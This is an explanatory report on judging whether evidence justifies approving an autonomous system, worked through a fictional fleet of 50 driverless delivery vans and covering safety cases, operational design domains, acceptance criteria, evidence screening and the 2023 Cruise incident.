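# Judging whether evidence is good enough to let an autonomous system operate

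## Background: how evidence enters a decision to let a system act

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without direct human control. Driverless cars and delivery vans are familiar examples, and some drones, ships, medical devices and software agents are also autonomous. Because these systems can injure people, someone has to decide whether to let one operate. That may be a regulator, a city, a hospital, a military command or a safety board inside the company that built it. They can't observe safety directly, so they must use test reports, simulation results, design analyses and records of earlier operation to judge whether confidence in the system is justified. Engineers call this work safety assurance.

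In a hypothetical case, an operator wants to use 50 driverless vans to deliver parcels in one city. The city's transport authority must approve the request, refuse it, or approve it with limits, such as allowing the vans only by day or only in some districts. The operator submits a thick file of evidence, but even if every figure in it is correct, the authority may still have no good reason to approve the request.

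### What makes a system autonomous

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomous systems by their capability to make decisions free from direct human control, and adds that this capability often covers only part of what the system does. For example, an office robot may carry packages by itself but rely on a person to load them. Similarly, people choose the parcels and addresses for the vans, but during the drive the software decides when to brake, when to pull out and how much room to leave a cyclist. SAE, the engineering body behind the common scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, prefers the word "automated" because humans still have a role in deciding where the vehicle goes and what it is for (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

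Running without a human at the controls is not new and does not by itself make approval especially hard. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of the Docklands Light Railway, an autonomous railway in London. Barriers keep people off its tracks, a signalling system controls the other trains, and such railways have good safety records. An autonomous van on a city street has neither protection, and its surroundings are complex, constantly changing and only partly visible to its sensors.

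The system's goal is also incomplete. A person driving from York to London fills in many details that nobody spelled out, and the designers of a driverless vehicle have to transfer all of that work to a computer. For example, delivering parcels properly includes giving way to a fire engine, though no customer would think to ask for it. McDermid and colleagues list this among the things a safe design must specify, and cite a 2023 crash in San Francisco as a sign that driverless cars do not always do it.

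They are also sceptical of the SAE levels as a measure of risk. A system that shares control with a human supervisor may be riskier than one that drives itself, because people find it hard to supervise a machine and to take over at short notice. So a system at a higher level does not necessarily need more evidence than one at a lower level.

### When a true result is no use

The operator's file might open with an accurate report of hundreds of test-track runs without a collision. But the vans ran last spring's software, and the operator has since replaced the part that detects pedestrians. The file might also contain a year's driving log without a single injury, but all of that driving took place on wide suburban roads, whereas the city has narrow streets with parked cars on both sides. A laboratory certificate might state that the camera software recognises 99% of the pedestrians in a standard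 set of images. But the authority wants to know whether the van will stop for a person, which also depends on how early the software recognises them, how fast the van is travelling and what the van does when the software misses someone. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes working out the safety of a whole vehicle from a component's score as a research problem.

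These faults show up only when someone compares the results with the decision. McDermid and colleagues make the same point with a humanoid robot that might be physically identical in a retirement home and in a factory. The two settings have different hazards, which need different controls, so evidence that justifies letting the robot operate in the factory may do little to justify it in the home.

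People often confuse the qualification of evidence with its suitability. *Qualification* is the finding that an item of evidence, or the method that produced it, is reliable enough for a stated use. *Suitability* is how well the evidence fits the particular role, claim and conditions that the decision concerns. Hawkins and colleagues ask for much the same two things when they require a safety argument to demonstrate "the appropriateness and trustworthiness of the evidence".

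Evidence can be reliable without being relevant to the decision, and vice versa. The suburban driving log may be complete, audited and impossible to tamper with, but still cover the wrong roads. A safety driver's handwritten notes on near misses may cover exactly the right streets, but nobody can tell what the driver left out. The authority should not rely on either as it stands. The remedy for the log is more driving in the city or a narrower permission, while the notes need to be replaced by a proper recording system. An authority that asks only whether the evidence is good is liable to take the log's audit stamp as proof that the log is relevant too.

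The two overlap somewhat. Qualification is always for a stated use, so a simulator that predicts braking distances well on dry asphalt may be worthless for predicting how drizzle affects a laser sensor. Hawkins and colleagues themselves place one question of fit, whether the test platform resembles the real system closely enough, under trustworthiness. Raising a doubt matters more than deciding which category it belongs to.

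Military testers use "suitability" for a property of the system, whereas this report uses it for a property of evidence. A defence glossary in a National Academies volume defines operational suitability as the degree to which a system "can be placed satisfactorily in field use", and includes reliability-related matters such as availability and maintainability, along with safety, training and much else. OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), written for US Navy testers, gives the example of a weapon that always hits its target when fired but is rarely available to fire. Similarly, a van that drives very well but spends four days a week in the workshop would be unsuitable in the military sense, though the workshop records showing this would be highly suitable evidence in the sense used here.

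### The terms of the decision

A system's *role* is the tasks it may perform, and where, when and under whose supervision it may perform them. The vans' role is to carry parcels from the depot to addresses in the city at any hour, watched by remote staff who can stop a van but cannot steer it.

A *claim* is the precise statement about the system that the evidence has to support. For example, "On the city's streets, the vans injure fewer people per kilometre than vans with human drivers do" is a claim because facts could show it to be false, whereas "The vans are safe" is too vague.

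The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions the designers built the system for, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. The vans' ODD might be streets with limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain but not in snow. It is hard to decide how finely to describe these conditions. Hawkins and colleagues, who use the broader term "operational domain model", observe that a list containing only "doors" would miss glass doors, which some sensors cannot detect, and that for a shuttle bus among pedestrians "people" is too coarse, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But if the description is too detailed, there are soon too many combinations to analyse.

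The ODD is the designers' account of the conditions the vans can handle, whereas the role is the permission the authority grants. The authority can grant less than the ODD would allow, for example daylight only. If it grants more, vans will operate in conditions they weren't prepared for. Even under a sensible role, a van can end up outside its ODD, for example when snow starts halfway through a delivery. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want a separate argument that the system stays safe outside its ODD.

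The *configuration* is the exact combination of software, trained model, hardware, settings and permissions that the operator tested or put on the road. The track report failed on this point because the operator later changed the pedestrian detector, so the report described a different configuration.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Nolte and colleagues argue that designers of a vehicle for open traffic can reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it, because at least some uncertainty about the outside world will always remain. The authority is therefore choosing how much risk to accept, from whom, and on whose behalf.

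That is why it needs an *acceptance criterion*, a threshold that a result must meet, set before anyone sees the result. People who choose the threshold afterwards tend to put it just below whatever the vans achieved. Engineering alone cannot determine the threshold. Nolte and colleagues, following the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, tie acceptable risk to the moral concepts of the society concerned, and Hawkins and colleagues take the criteria from separate legal and ethical work. They also warn that a comparison with human drivers may not settle the matter, because people may tolerate a different level of risk from a machine than from a person doing the same job.

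### The safety case

The usual way to bring all this together is a *safety case*: a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated role. The definition that Hawkins and colleagues adopt asks for "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case", and ties it to a given application in a given operating environment. There are several notations. The plainest is Claims-Argument-Evidence, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes as one of the foundational models. For one small part of the vans' case it might look like this:

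- Claim: within its ODD, a van does not hit an adult who steps into the road from between parked vehicles.
- Argument: wherever parked vehicles hide the kerb, the van slows until it can stop within the distance it can see to be clear, so it can stop for a person who appears at the edge of that distance.
- Evidence: a track-test report on the current configuration, in which a dummy stepped out at a range of distances and speeds, on wet and dry surfaces, without contact.

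People tend to skip the middle line, which is the argument. Without it, the authority has to guess how the evidence is supposed to support the claim. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer see what to challenge. This one depends on the unstated assumption that the van always notices when something hides the kerb. It also covers only a person who appears at the edge of the clear distance, although someone can step out much closer than that. Engineers call specific reasons for doubt like these defeaters.

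Building a full case means splitting a large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to settle. Hawkins and colleagues first split the claim that a system is "sufficiently safe throughout its operational life" into safety inside the intended operating context and safety outside it, then work down through hazards, requirements and design to test results.

The purpose throughout is to support a decision about deployment, which a regulator may oversee. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) describes how the new UN regulations on automated driving are built on the same form. But the form does not define how much evidence is enough, and McDermid and colleagues concede that neither their own approach nor the standards are precise about this.

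### Why older certification fits learned systems poorly

In conventional certification, engineers list what a part must do, an inspector or a test house checks each item, and the part passes or fails. This method is sound for a brake hose because engineers can state the requirement more or less completely (hold this pressure, at this temperature, for this long) and can cut the hose open to see why it holds.

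Careful design of this sort gives good grounds, before any test takes place, to expect that the system is safe. Testing then confirms or refutes that expectation. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles whom Nolte and colleagues quote, has said that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The Vee is the standard diagram of the engineering process, with requirements running down one side and the matching tests up the other. When the design gives weaker grounds for confidence, confidence has to depend more on the tests, and no test programme covers every street scene.

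Part of the difficulty is that learned systems are hard to specify. Engineers train them on examples, so their objectives are, as McDermid and colleagues put it, not directly defined, and there is no full list of requirements to check the van against. Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. It attributes the gap to unpredictable surroundings, the system's complexity and the growing share of decisions that people hand over to it. Standards that look mainly for faults can miss the resulting hazards. An introduction to automated driving from the University of York warns that a function can run on fault-free hardware, do exactly what its specification demands, and still cause serious hazards. *ISO 26262* was not written with learned software in mind, and *Assuring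 the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) cites an analysis by Salay and colleagues that proposed adaptations to it.

Inspecting the model fails as well. Nolte and colleagues write that a large model may contain up to trillions of interacting parameters, and that engineers cannot tell from them why it produced a given output. Engineers also cannot safely assume that a small change in the input will cause only a small change in the output. If the van recognises a pedestrian in one camera frame, that is weaker evidence than common sense suggests that it will do so in an almost identical frame.

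Nolte and colleagues spend most of their paper arguing that machine learning is not to blame for all of this. In one of their examples, much like the one above, a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked vehicle. If the designers never specified that parked vehicles create hidden areas where people may be, the car approaches too fast, whether its software was learned or written by hand. If the software was learned, fixing the omission also means making sure that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. The omission itself arises because the street is an open environment. On a closed railway track, by contrast, people can approve an autonomous system by fairly traditional means. The University of York's *Closing the Gaps* (2022) treats openness as a spectrum, on which the degree that designers can manage safely will shift as methods improve.

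People disagree about how far along that spectrum a city street lies. Burton and Herd (2023) report significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for complex learned functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. Regulators have gone ahead regardless, using different tools. The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems cites their complexity as the reason for requiring documentation from the manufacturer in addition to performance requirements and tests. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) identifies the main changes in that regulation: it confines the system to an ODD, uses scenarios to test the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the mechanism of each part, and moves much of the checking onto public roads and into the period after sale.

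Eriksson strongly criticizes the result because the uncertainty remains unresolved at approval and the public become subjects in an experiment with no end date. This criticism has some merit for the 50 vans. The city's approval would rest partly on things nobody will learn until the vans are driving among people who never volunteered for a trial. The authority can reduce that uncertainty by granting the vans a narrower role, but it cannot eliminate it while they share the street with everyone else.

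## Stating the role, the claim and the strength of evidence required

Suppose the operator, which first asked to run the vans at any hour, now narrows its request to daytime. Before anyone opens the evidence file, the operator and the authority should define the decision in writing: the role, the boundary of the system, the harm if the decision is wrong, and the claim with its acceptance criterion. Seeing the results first can bias how people frame the question as easily as where they set the threshold. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) had a similar worry. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, they described how Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, builds its safety case. They published the method separately from the results, partly to reduce suspicions that the company would report only favourable outcomes.

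### The role and the boundary of the system

The request is for 50 vans to deliver parcels in daytime on city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h. Together they would drive 7,500 km a day, or 150 km per van. The example and its figures are fictional.

The fleet size and daily distance belong in the role because they affect how many people the vans could hurt. If the operator doubled the fleet, the city could expect twice as many crashes even if the crash rate per kilometre stayed the same. "Daytime" also needs a definition, since it might end at sunset or when the street lights come on. The authority chooses sunrise to sunset, and specifies what a van must do if it still has parcels on board at sunset. Results from night driving can stay in the file, but they describe conditions outside the role.

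The boundary of the system is less obvious. Favarò and colleagues assess Waymo's whole taxi service, not just the driving software. They argue that a company with a fleet on the road can only assess it thoroughly at that level. They include dispatching, rider support, roadside assistance and the remote staff who give a car information and direction but never drive it. Their assessment therefore covers hazards such as badly secured cargo or a stranger getting into the vehicle.

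For the vans, the boundary should include the people who load them, the technicians who clean and align the sensors, the remote staff, and the mobile network that carries a stop command. A technician might refit a camera slightly out of line, and the software would then put the kerb in the wrong place even though it was working exactly as it did in testing. If the boundary contained only the software, the operator could leave that hazard out and still submit a complete file. Remote supervision matters for the same reason, because a trial in which one person watches a few vans tests a different system from a regular service in which one person watches many more.

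### From "the vans are safe" to a testable claim

The operator's covering letter opens with "The vans are safe." It takes several rewrites to turn that into something the evidence could contradict:

1. "The vans rarely injure anyone." This names a harm, but everyone can decide afterwards what "rarely" meant.
2. "The vans have at most one injury crash per 2 million km." There is now a threshold, but the operator could meet it with easy kilometres on a motorway.
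3. "In their current configuration, in daytime, on city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, the vans have at most one injury crash per 2 million km." The conditions now match the role, but nobody has settled how sure the authority must be.
4. The same sentence, with "and the evidence must establish this with 95% confidence."

The rest of the example uses the fourth version of the claim. The 95% means that vans with a worse crash rate than claimed would pass the authority's test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the vans have a 95% chance of being safe.

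An "injury crash" here means any collision involving a van in which someone is injured, whoever was at fault. Fault doesn't matter because a van that brakes for no visible reason will get hit from behind more often, and because counting only crashes the van "caused" would lead to an argument about blame after every incident. The rule may seem hard on the operator when, for example, another driver hits a van from behind at a red light. The authority counts injuries from level 1 upwards on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which Favarò and colleagues use and which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).

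At 7,500 km a day, the fleet covers 2 million km in about 267 days, so vans that only just met the threshold would have an injury crash roughly every nine months. The people approving the system should know this before they sign.

The car industry's standards separate the acceptance criterion from the *validation target*, which Favarò and colleagues, quoting ISO 21448, define as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". The criterion here is the crash rate. If the operator relied on driving records alone, the target would be about 6 million km without an injury crash, which would take the whole fleet more than two years to drive. The operator will need other kinds of evidence to get an answer sooner.

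A crash rate can also hide poor handling of rare situations. Favarò and colleagues distinguish criteria that apply to a single event from criteria that make sense only in aggregate, and the crash-rate claim is aggregate. A fleet could satisfy it while handling wheelchair users badly if it encountered few of them. The authority therefore also keeps narrower claims, such as the earlier one about an adult who steps out from between parked vehicles.

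### Which standard of safety to apply

The authority could have set the threshold at one crash per million kilometres or one per ten million, depending on what it means by "safe enough". The three main definitions are free of unreasonable risk, as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and safer than the average driver.

*Absence of unreasonable risk* is the established definition of safety in vehicle engineering. Favarò and colleagues note that it is also a legal requirement for vehicles on American roads. The definition depends on some public agreement about how much risk is acceptable. In practice, engineers assess each hazard. A draft international standard that Favarò and colleagues quote calls for explicit criteria "for each known source of harm", and Waymo groups its hazards into those built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors; those in its driving, such as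 passing too close to a cyclist; and those in running the service.

Under this standard, the vans' file would need a hazard analysis, with a criterion and evidence for each hazard. A good crash rate would not make up for a missing analysis of what happens when the brakes fail. The standard's advantage is that it covers dangers no human driver poses, such as a faulty update that affects all 50 vans on the same morning.

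The weakness is that the developer often judges what is unreasonable, and can choose criteria it already expects to meet. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, which they trace to Leveson (2020), that safety cases tend to collect favourable findings. Their answer is to publish the method, which helps outsiders spot a threshold that is too lenient, although the company still sets it.

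*A competent and careful human driver* is the comparison in the new UN rules on automated driving. The vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They combine this standard with the previous one. The draft, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), requires a system to be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and to drive at least as well as such a person. UN News (2026) shortened the phrase to "a competent human driver", which leaves out the requirement to be careful, and many competent drivers are not careful about speed.

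Nobody keeps separate crash records for careful drivers, so crash statistics cannot show directly that a van meets this standard. The evidence has to come mostly from specific situations. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

But manufacturers can interpret the concept of a careful driver in different ways. In a May 2026 paper for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept. The UK allowed for both "reference driver" and "behaviour-based" approaches.

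Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of one of the vans, which is travelling at 50 km/h. A reference driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres, so a van that hits the pedestrian fails the comparison. If the manufacturer assumes a reaction time of one and a half seconds, the reference driver needs about 35 metres and hits the pedestrian too, so the same van passes. A behaviour-based test could instead check whether the van had already slowed down because parked vehicles hid the kerb, as a careful driver would. The evidence would then be the van's speed on the approach, which can be measured even on the many days when nobody steps out.

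Critics can fairly say that such a flexible standard lets two manufacturers pass by comparing their systems with two different hypothetical people. UNECE's experts were still working on the interpretation when the rules were adopted, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) anticipated a restructured text for a meeting that September.

*Safer than the average driver* is the easiest standard to explain, and the argument for it is strong. If the vans replace average drivers and crash less often, fewer people get hurt. The evidence is two crash rates, one for the vans and one for human drivers. The comparison is only fair if the people drove similar vehicles on the same streets in daylight, and if both counts use the same definition of an injury crash. Police records miss many minor crashes that a van's sensors would log, so using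 them for the human rate makes the vans look worse. Comparing the vans with a national average makes them look better, because that average includes drunk drivers at night.

That second problem is also an objection to the standard itself. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones, and a delivery firm would not keep an employee who drove like that. An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. If the vans halved injuries to people in cars but injured more cyclists, the total might still fall, and cyclists would have good reason to object. The comparison also requires a lot of driving in the role, which the operator does not have before approval.

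The authority can choose more than one. In the example, it uses the crash rate as its criterion for injuries overall, requires a hazard analysis for dangers that the rate would miss or reveal too late, and uses careful-driver tests for particular situations. If it wanted to describe the vans as safer than human drivers, it would also have to derive a comparable human crash rate from the city's records, because the fictional figure of one per 2 million km is not such a rate.

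### Scaling the evidence to the risk

Once the claim is fixed, the authority has to decide how strictly to examine each piece of evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out a procedure for a similar problem in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), its draft guidance for companies that use an AI model to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance was "still pending finalization" in July 2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. It is non-binding and does not cover autonomous vehicles, so applying it to the vans is an analogy.

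The analogy works best for the tools that produce evidence. Suppose the operator uses a simulator to show that the vans stop for people who step out from between parked vehicles. FDA's seven steps would then go like this:

1. Define the question. Here it is whether a van avoids hitting an adult who steps out.
2. Define the *context of use*, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering the question. The simulator predicts whether the van stops, on wet and dry streets at up to 50 km/h, and track tests will check a sample of its predictions.
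3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for that use, with more demanding criteria where the risk is higher.
5. Carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the regulator.
6. Document the results and every departure from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

*Model risk* in the third step is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. It combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the output counts relative to the other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how severe and how likely a bad outcome from a wrong decision would be.

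The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants an AI model to identify low-risk trial participants who can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The decision would rest on the model alone, and if it is wrong, someone could have the reaction at home without proper treatment. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks from images that each one contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence of a mistake is also high, but staff independently measure a sample from every batch. The last two rows of the table apply the same reasoning to the vans.

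| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: the model alone decides who goes home | High | High | High |
| Drug B: the model checks every vial, and staff measure a sample | Low | High | Medium |
| Vans: the simulator is the only evidence that they stop | High | High | High |
| Vans: independent track tests carry most of the weight | Low | High | Medium |

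FDA rates the consequence of a wrong decision separately from how the model is used. More track tests reduce the simulator's influence, but they don't reduce the harm to a pedestrian if the authority is wrong. To reduce that consequence, the authority would have to change the decision itself, for instance by approving fewer vans or a lower speed.

The influence rating is easier to abuse. An operator with a dozen sources of evidence could describe each as minor, so that none gets close scrutiny. Drug B has its lower rating because the staff's measurements are independent of the AI system. The track tests would be a much weaker check if the operator chose scenarios because the simulator already handled them well. FDA gives no formula for the ratings and leaves them to expert judgement.

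For the fourth step, FDA says a plan might describe the model, the data behind it, how the developers trained it and how they will evaluate it. Test data should be independent of the data used in development, and performance figures should come with confidence intervals. The data should also be relevant and reliable, a distinction close to the one between suitability and qualification. When a person works with the model, the developers should evaluate the two together. For the vans, that means testing whether remote staff notice a problem and stop the van in time.

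If the simulator is found at the seventh step not to be credible enough, the operator can add other evidence so that less depends on the simulator, test it more rigorously or give it more development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise, the operator has to narrow or abandon the context of use. For example, it might use the simulator only for dry streets and rely on track tests for wet ones.

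The analogy is weaker for the driving software. People use a simulator's results to make a decision, whereas driving software controls the van within a fraction of a second, usually without anyone reviewing its choice first. The software's influence is therefore high almost by definition. Remote staff reduce that influence only in situations that develop slowly enough for them to step in, and they could not do so in time if a pedestrian stepped out from between parked vehicles.

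## Screening each item of evidence before use

The authority now has a precise claim and can open the operator's file. The first step is qualification, which means deciding separately for each item of evidence whether it is reliable enough to use.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort evidence into seven categories. They reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases relied on tests and audits without stating how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence was. The examples in the table come from the vans' file.

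| Category | Example | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Track runs with a dummy pedestrian | What the van did in those conditions | No set of tests covers every street |
| Comparative | Detection rates for the old and new software | Whether the van does better than something already in use | The older system may not have been safe |
| Model-based | A calculated probability of injury | How several uncertainties combine | The assumptions may be wrong |
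| Expert-derived | Specialists' review of the hazard list | Dangers that nobody has measured yet | Other specialists might disagree |
| Formal | A proof that a stop command always overrides the driving software | That a property holds in every state of a mathematical model | The model may omit something about the real van |
| Operational | Logs from a pilot in another city | How the vans and staff perform in real use | Rare failures may not have happened yet |
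| Mechanistic | An analysis of what the pedestrian detector responds to | Why the software behaves as it does | The explanation may be incomplete |

Lee and colleagues deliberately let the categories overlap. Formal proofs have their own category but also appear under mechanistic evidence. A benchmark is a kind of test, so it is both comparative and empirical. A simulation can be empirical, when it runs the software through a scenario, or model-based, when it estimates how often harm would occur. Process records, such as minutes of design reviews, have no category of their own. Audit trails and approval records count as operational evidence, although a signed approval form doesn't show how a van drove.

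Several items of evidence can draw on the same measurements, which does little harm as long as nobody counts the same measurement twice. One week at the test track could produce a test report, a comparison with the old software and an input to a risk calculation. If the speed sensor was faulty, all three are wrong.

Formal proofs need particular care because readers may take "proved" to mean that the matter is settled. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with software that recognises stop signs. A tool called DeepCert adds simulated fog to each image in a test set and can prove that, below a certain density, the software will not misclassify any of them. The proof covers every density below that limit, which no series of tests could do. But it covers only those images, and only fog that behaves like the simulated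 kind. According to the paper, such methods also can't yet handle the large networks used in many industrial applications.

### What UL 4600, SACE and AMLAS require

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), first published in 2020, is an American standard for judging the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case has to address, including testing, data integrity and the checking of tools. It largely leaves the manufacturer to choose the evidence, but sets some minimums. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites one from the voting draft: a manufacturer who claims that a vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably must report at least how often the vehicle misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there.

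The manufacturer also has a good deal of freedom over the conclusion. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means in it. UL describes its own requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so the authority should not treat conformity with them as settling whether the system may operate.

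SACE, the University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, is more specific about tests. It requires a plan that states each test case and its required result, and justifies the test coverage and environment. It also requires a log of who did what and when, including any problems and how the team fixed them.

AMLAS, the method that Paterson and colleagues describe, covers components that engineers train on labelled examples. It requires evidence about the finished model and about whether the data are relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes and complete enough to cover the expected conditions. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to find and remove signs that British roads don't use. They also keep logs of how they produced the data and why they made each decision about the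 model.

An authority can use these documents to assemble a short checklist for a single report, though none of them is such a checklist itself. The seven questions below are meant to be asked in order. Screening continues after a bad answer because the other answers show whether the item is worth repairing.

### Which version, and whose result?

The authority should first ask which configuration the testers used. Typical warning signs are a report that refers only to "the van" or a software version that does not match the operator's release records. Settings matter too, since a van with a lower speed limit in its software will stop sooner. If the report only left out the version number, the authority may find it in the original logs. If the testers used a different version, the operator must repeat the tests or show that the difference between versions does not affect the result.

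Whoever screens the evidence should then ask who produced the result and what they stood to gain. A test team whose bonus depends on the launch date may still report honestly, but it has a reason to judge doubtful runs leniently. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins and Kelly, scales the required independence to the danger. It calls for a separate organisation where the software's contribution to a hazard is critical and a separate department for the middle levels, while a separate person is enough at the lowest level.

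UL 4600 is less strict about independence. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's main contributors, it requires an independent assessor but not an external one, and this person mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team assess the technical substance, so the people who judge whether the evidence is convincing may be colleagues of those who produced it. The authority can often make up for a lack of independence by having an outsider reanalyse the raw data or watch the team repeat a sample of the tests.

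### Is the record complete and unaltered?

A gap in the timestamps, a video that starts late and a spreadsheet without its logs all suggest that something is missing. To detect later changes, testers can compute a hash of each file, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone edits the file, and give it to someone else on the day of the test. A hash computed a year later can't reveal changes made during that year. If the original logs survive, the operator can restore a damaged record from them. Otherwise the authority should exclude the item.

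A genuine recording can still mislead if it stops too early. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it as it tried to pull over.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), staff showed the department footage that ended when the taxi first stopped, and did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the longer video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, but a poor internet connection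 had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. It also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging aloud.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver. It said that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the United States, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars.

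There is less room for dispute about the written reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, found that Cruise's early crash reports had omitted the dragging, and the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. The official record therefore shows that the written account was incomplete, but Cruise and the DMV never agreed about what the DMV saw on the screen.

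A regulator can avoid that argument by collecting the files instead of watching a presentation. For the vans, the authority could require the video and vehicle log of any crash to run from 30 seconds before impact until staff have secured the van. A clip that ended at the first stop would then fail screening even if every frame was authentic.

### Pass criteria, test data and tools

Someone should also check whether the testers set the pass criteria before testing. SACE requires a stated result in the plan, so this is easy to check if the plan has a reliable date. Without a reliable date, an oddly precise threshold is a clue that the testers set it afterwards. If the longest stopping distance was 26.3 metres and the limit is 26.5, the authority should ask where 26.5 came from. The operator can defend a limit that it took from an older regulation. If it chose the limit after seeing the results,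 it has to set a criterion now and run new tests, because rewriting the plan can't repair the report.

For learned software, the test data must also be separate from the training data. A model that has already seen the test images may recognise those images without having learned to recognise pedestrians in general. AMLAS uses three sets of data. Developers build the model with *development data*, compare candidate versions with *internal test data*, and have no access to the *verification data* until they consider the model ready for release. Paterson and colleagues want people other than the developers to collect and manage the verification data, and to include many difficult but realistic cases.

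Leakage between the training and test sets is easy to miss because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart on the same drive are different files but almost the same picture. An unusually high test score that drops on fresh images may indicate leakage. If images from the same drive appear in both sets, removing them from the test set may be enough, provided plenty of other test images remain.

Passing a test set is not enough if the developers have used that set repeatedly to find and fix mistakes. A pass then shows only that the software is free of the bugs those tests can find. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the "pesticide paradox", borrowing a term from software testing. In this case, the operator needs new test cases.

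The next question is whether anyone checked the tools used to produce the evidence. Suppose a script reads the vans' logs and marks each run as a pass or a fail. If it treats missing data as "no contact", it will pass a run in which the sensor failed. An engineer can find this error by comparing a sample of the script's results with the video, and can usually fix it by correcting the script and rerunning it on the raw logs.

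Aviation has formal rules for this in DO-330, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011 alongside DO-178C, its standard for airborne software. A tool needs *qualification* if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the software standard requires and nobody verifies its output. There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool's error could do and how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be:

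- A tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft software, such as a program that writes code, could insert an error. It needs TQL-1 for the most critical software and TQL-4 for the least critical software that needs a qualified tool.
- A checking tool could miss an error. If engineers also use its result to justify skipping some other check or development step, it needs TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software and TQL-5 for the next two.
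- A checking tool that replaces only the check it performs needs TQL-5. Its user has to state what the tool must do in this project and show that it does so, but does not need records of how the supplier developed it.

These rules do not bind a delivery company, but the same reasoning applies. The scoring script could only miss a failure, so a modest check is enough unless the operator stops reviewing the videos because of the script. The program that trains the pedestrian detector should be checked much more closely because its errors become part of the van's software. The next section covers the further problems that simulators raise.

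### Where are the failed runs?

The last question is whether any runs were left out of the report. Signs of this include missing run numbers and a track booking long enough for 150 runs when the report contains 100. The operator can add the missing runs and recalculate the result if it kept the logs. If it deleted them, nobody can work out the failure rate, and even a perfect score on the remaining runs is very weak evidence.

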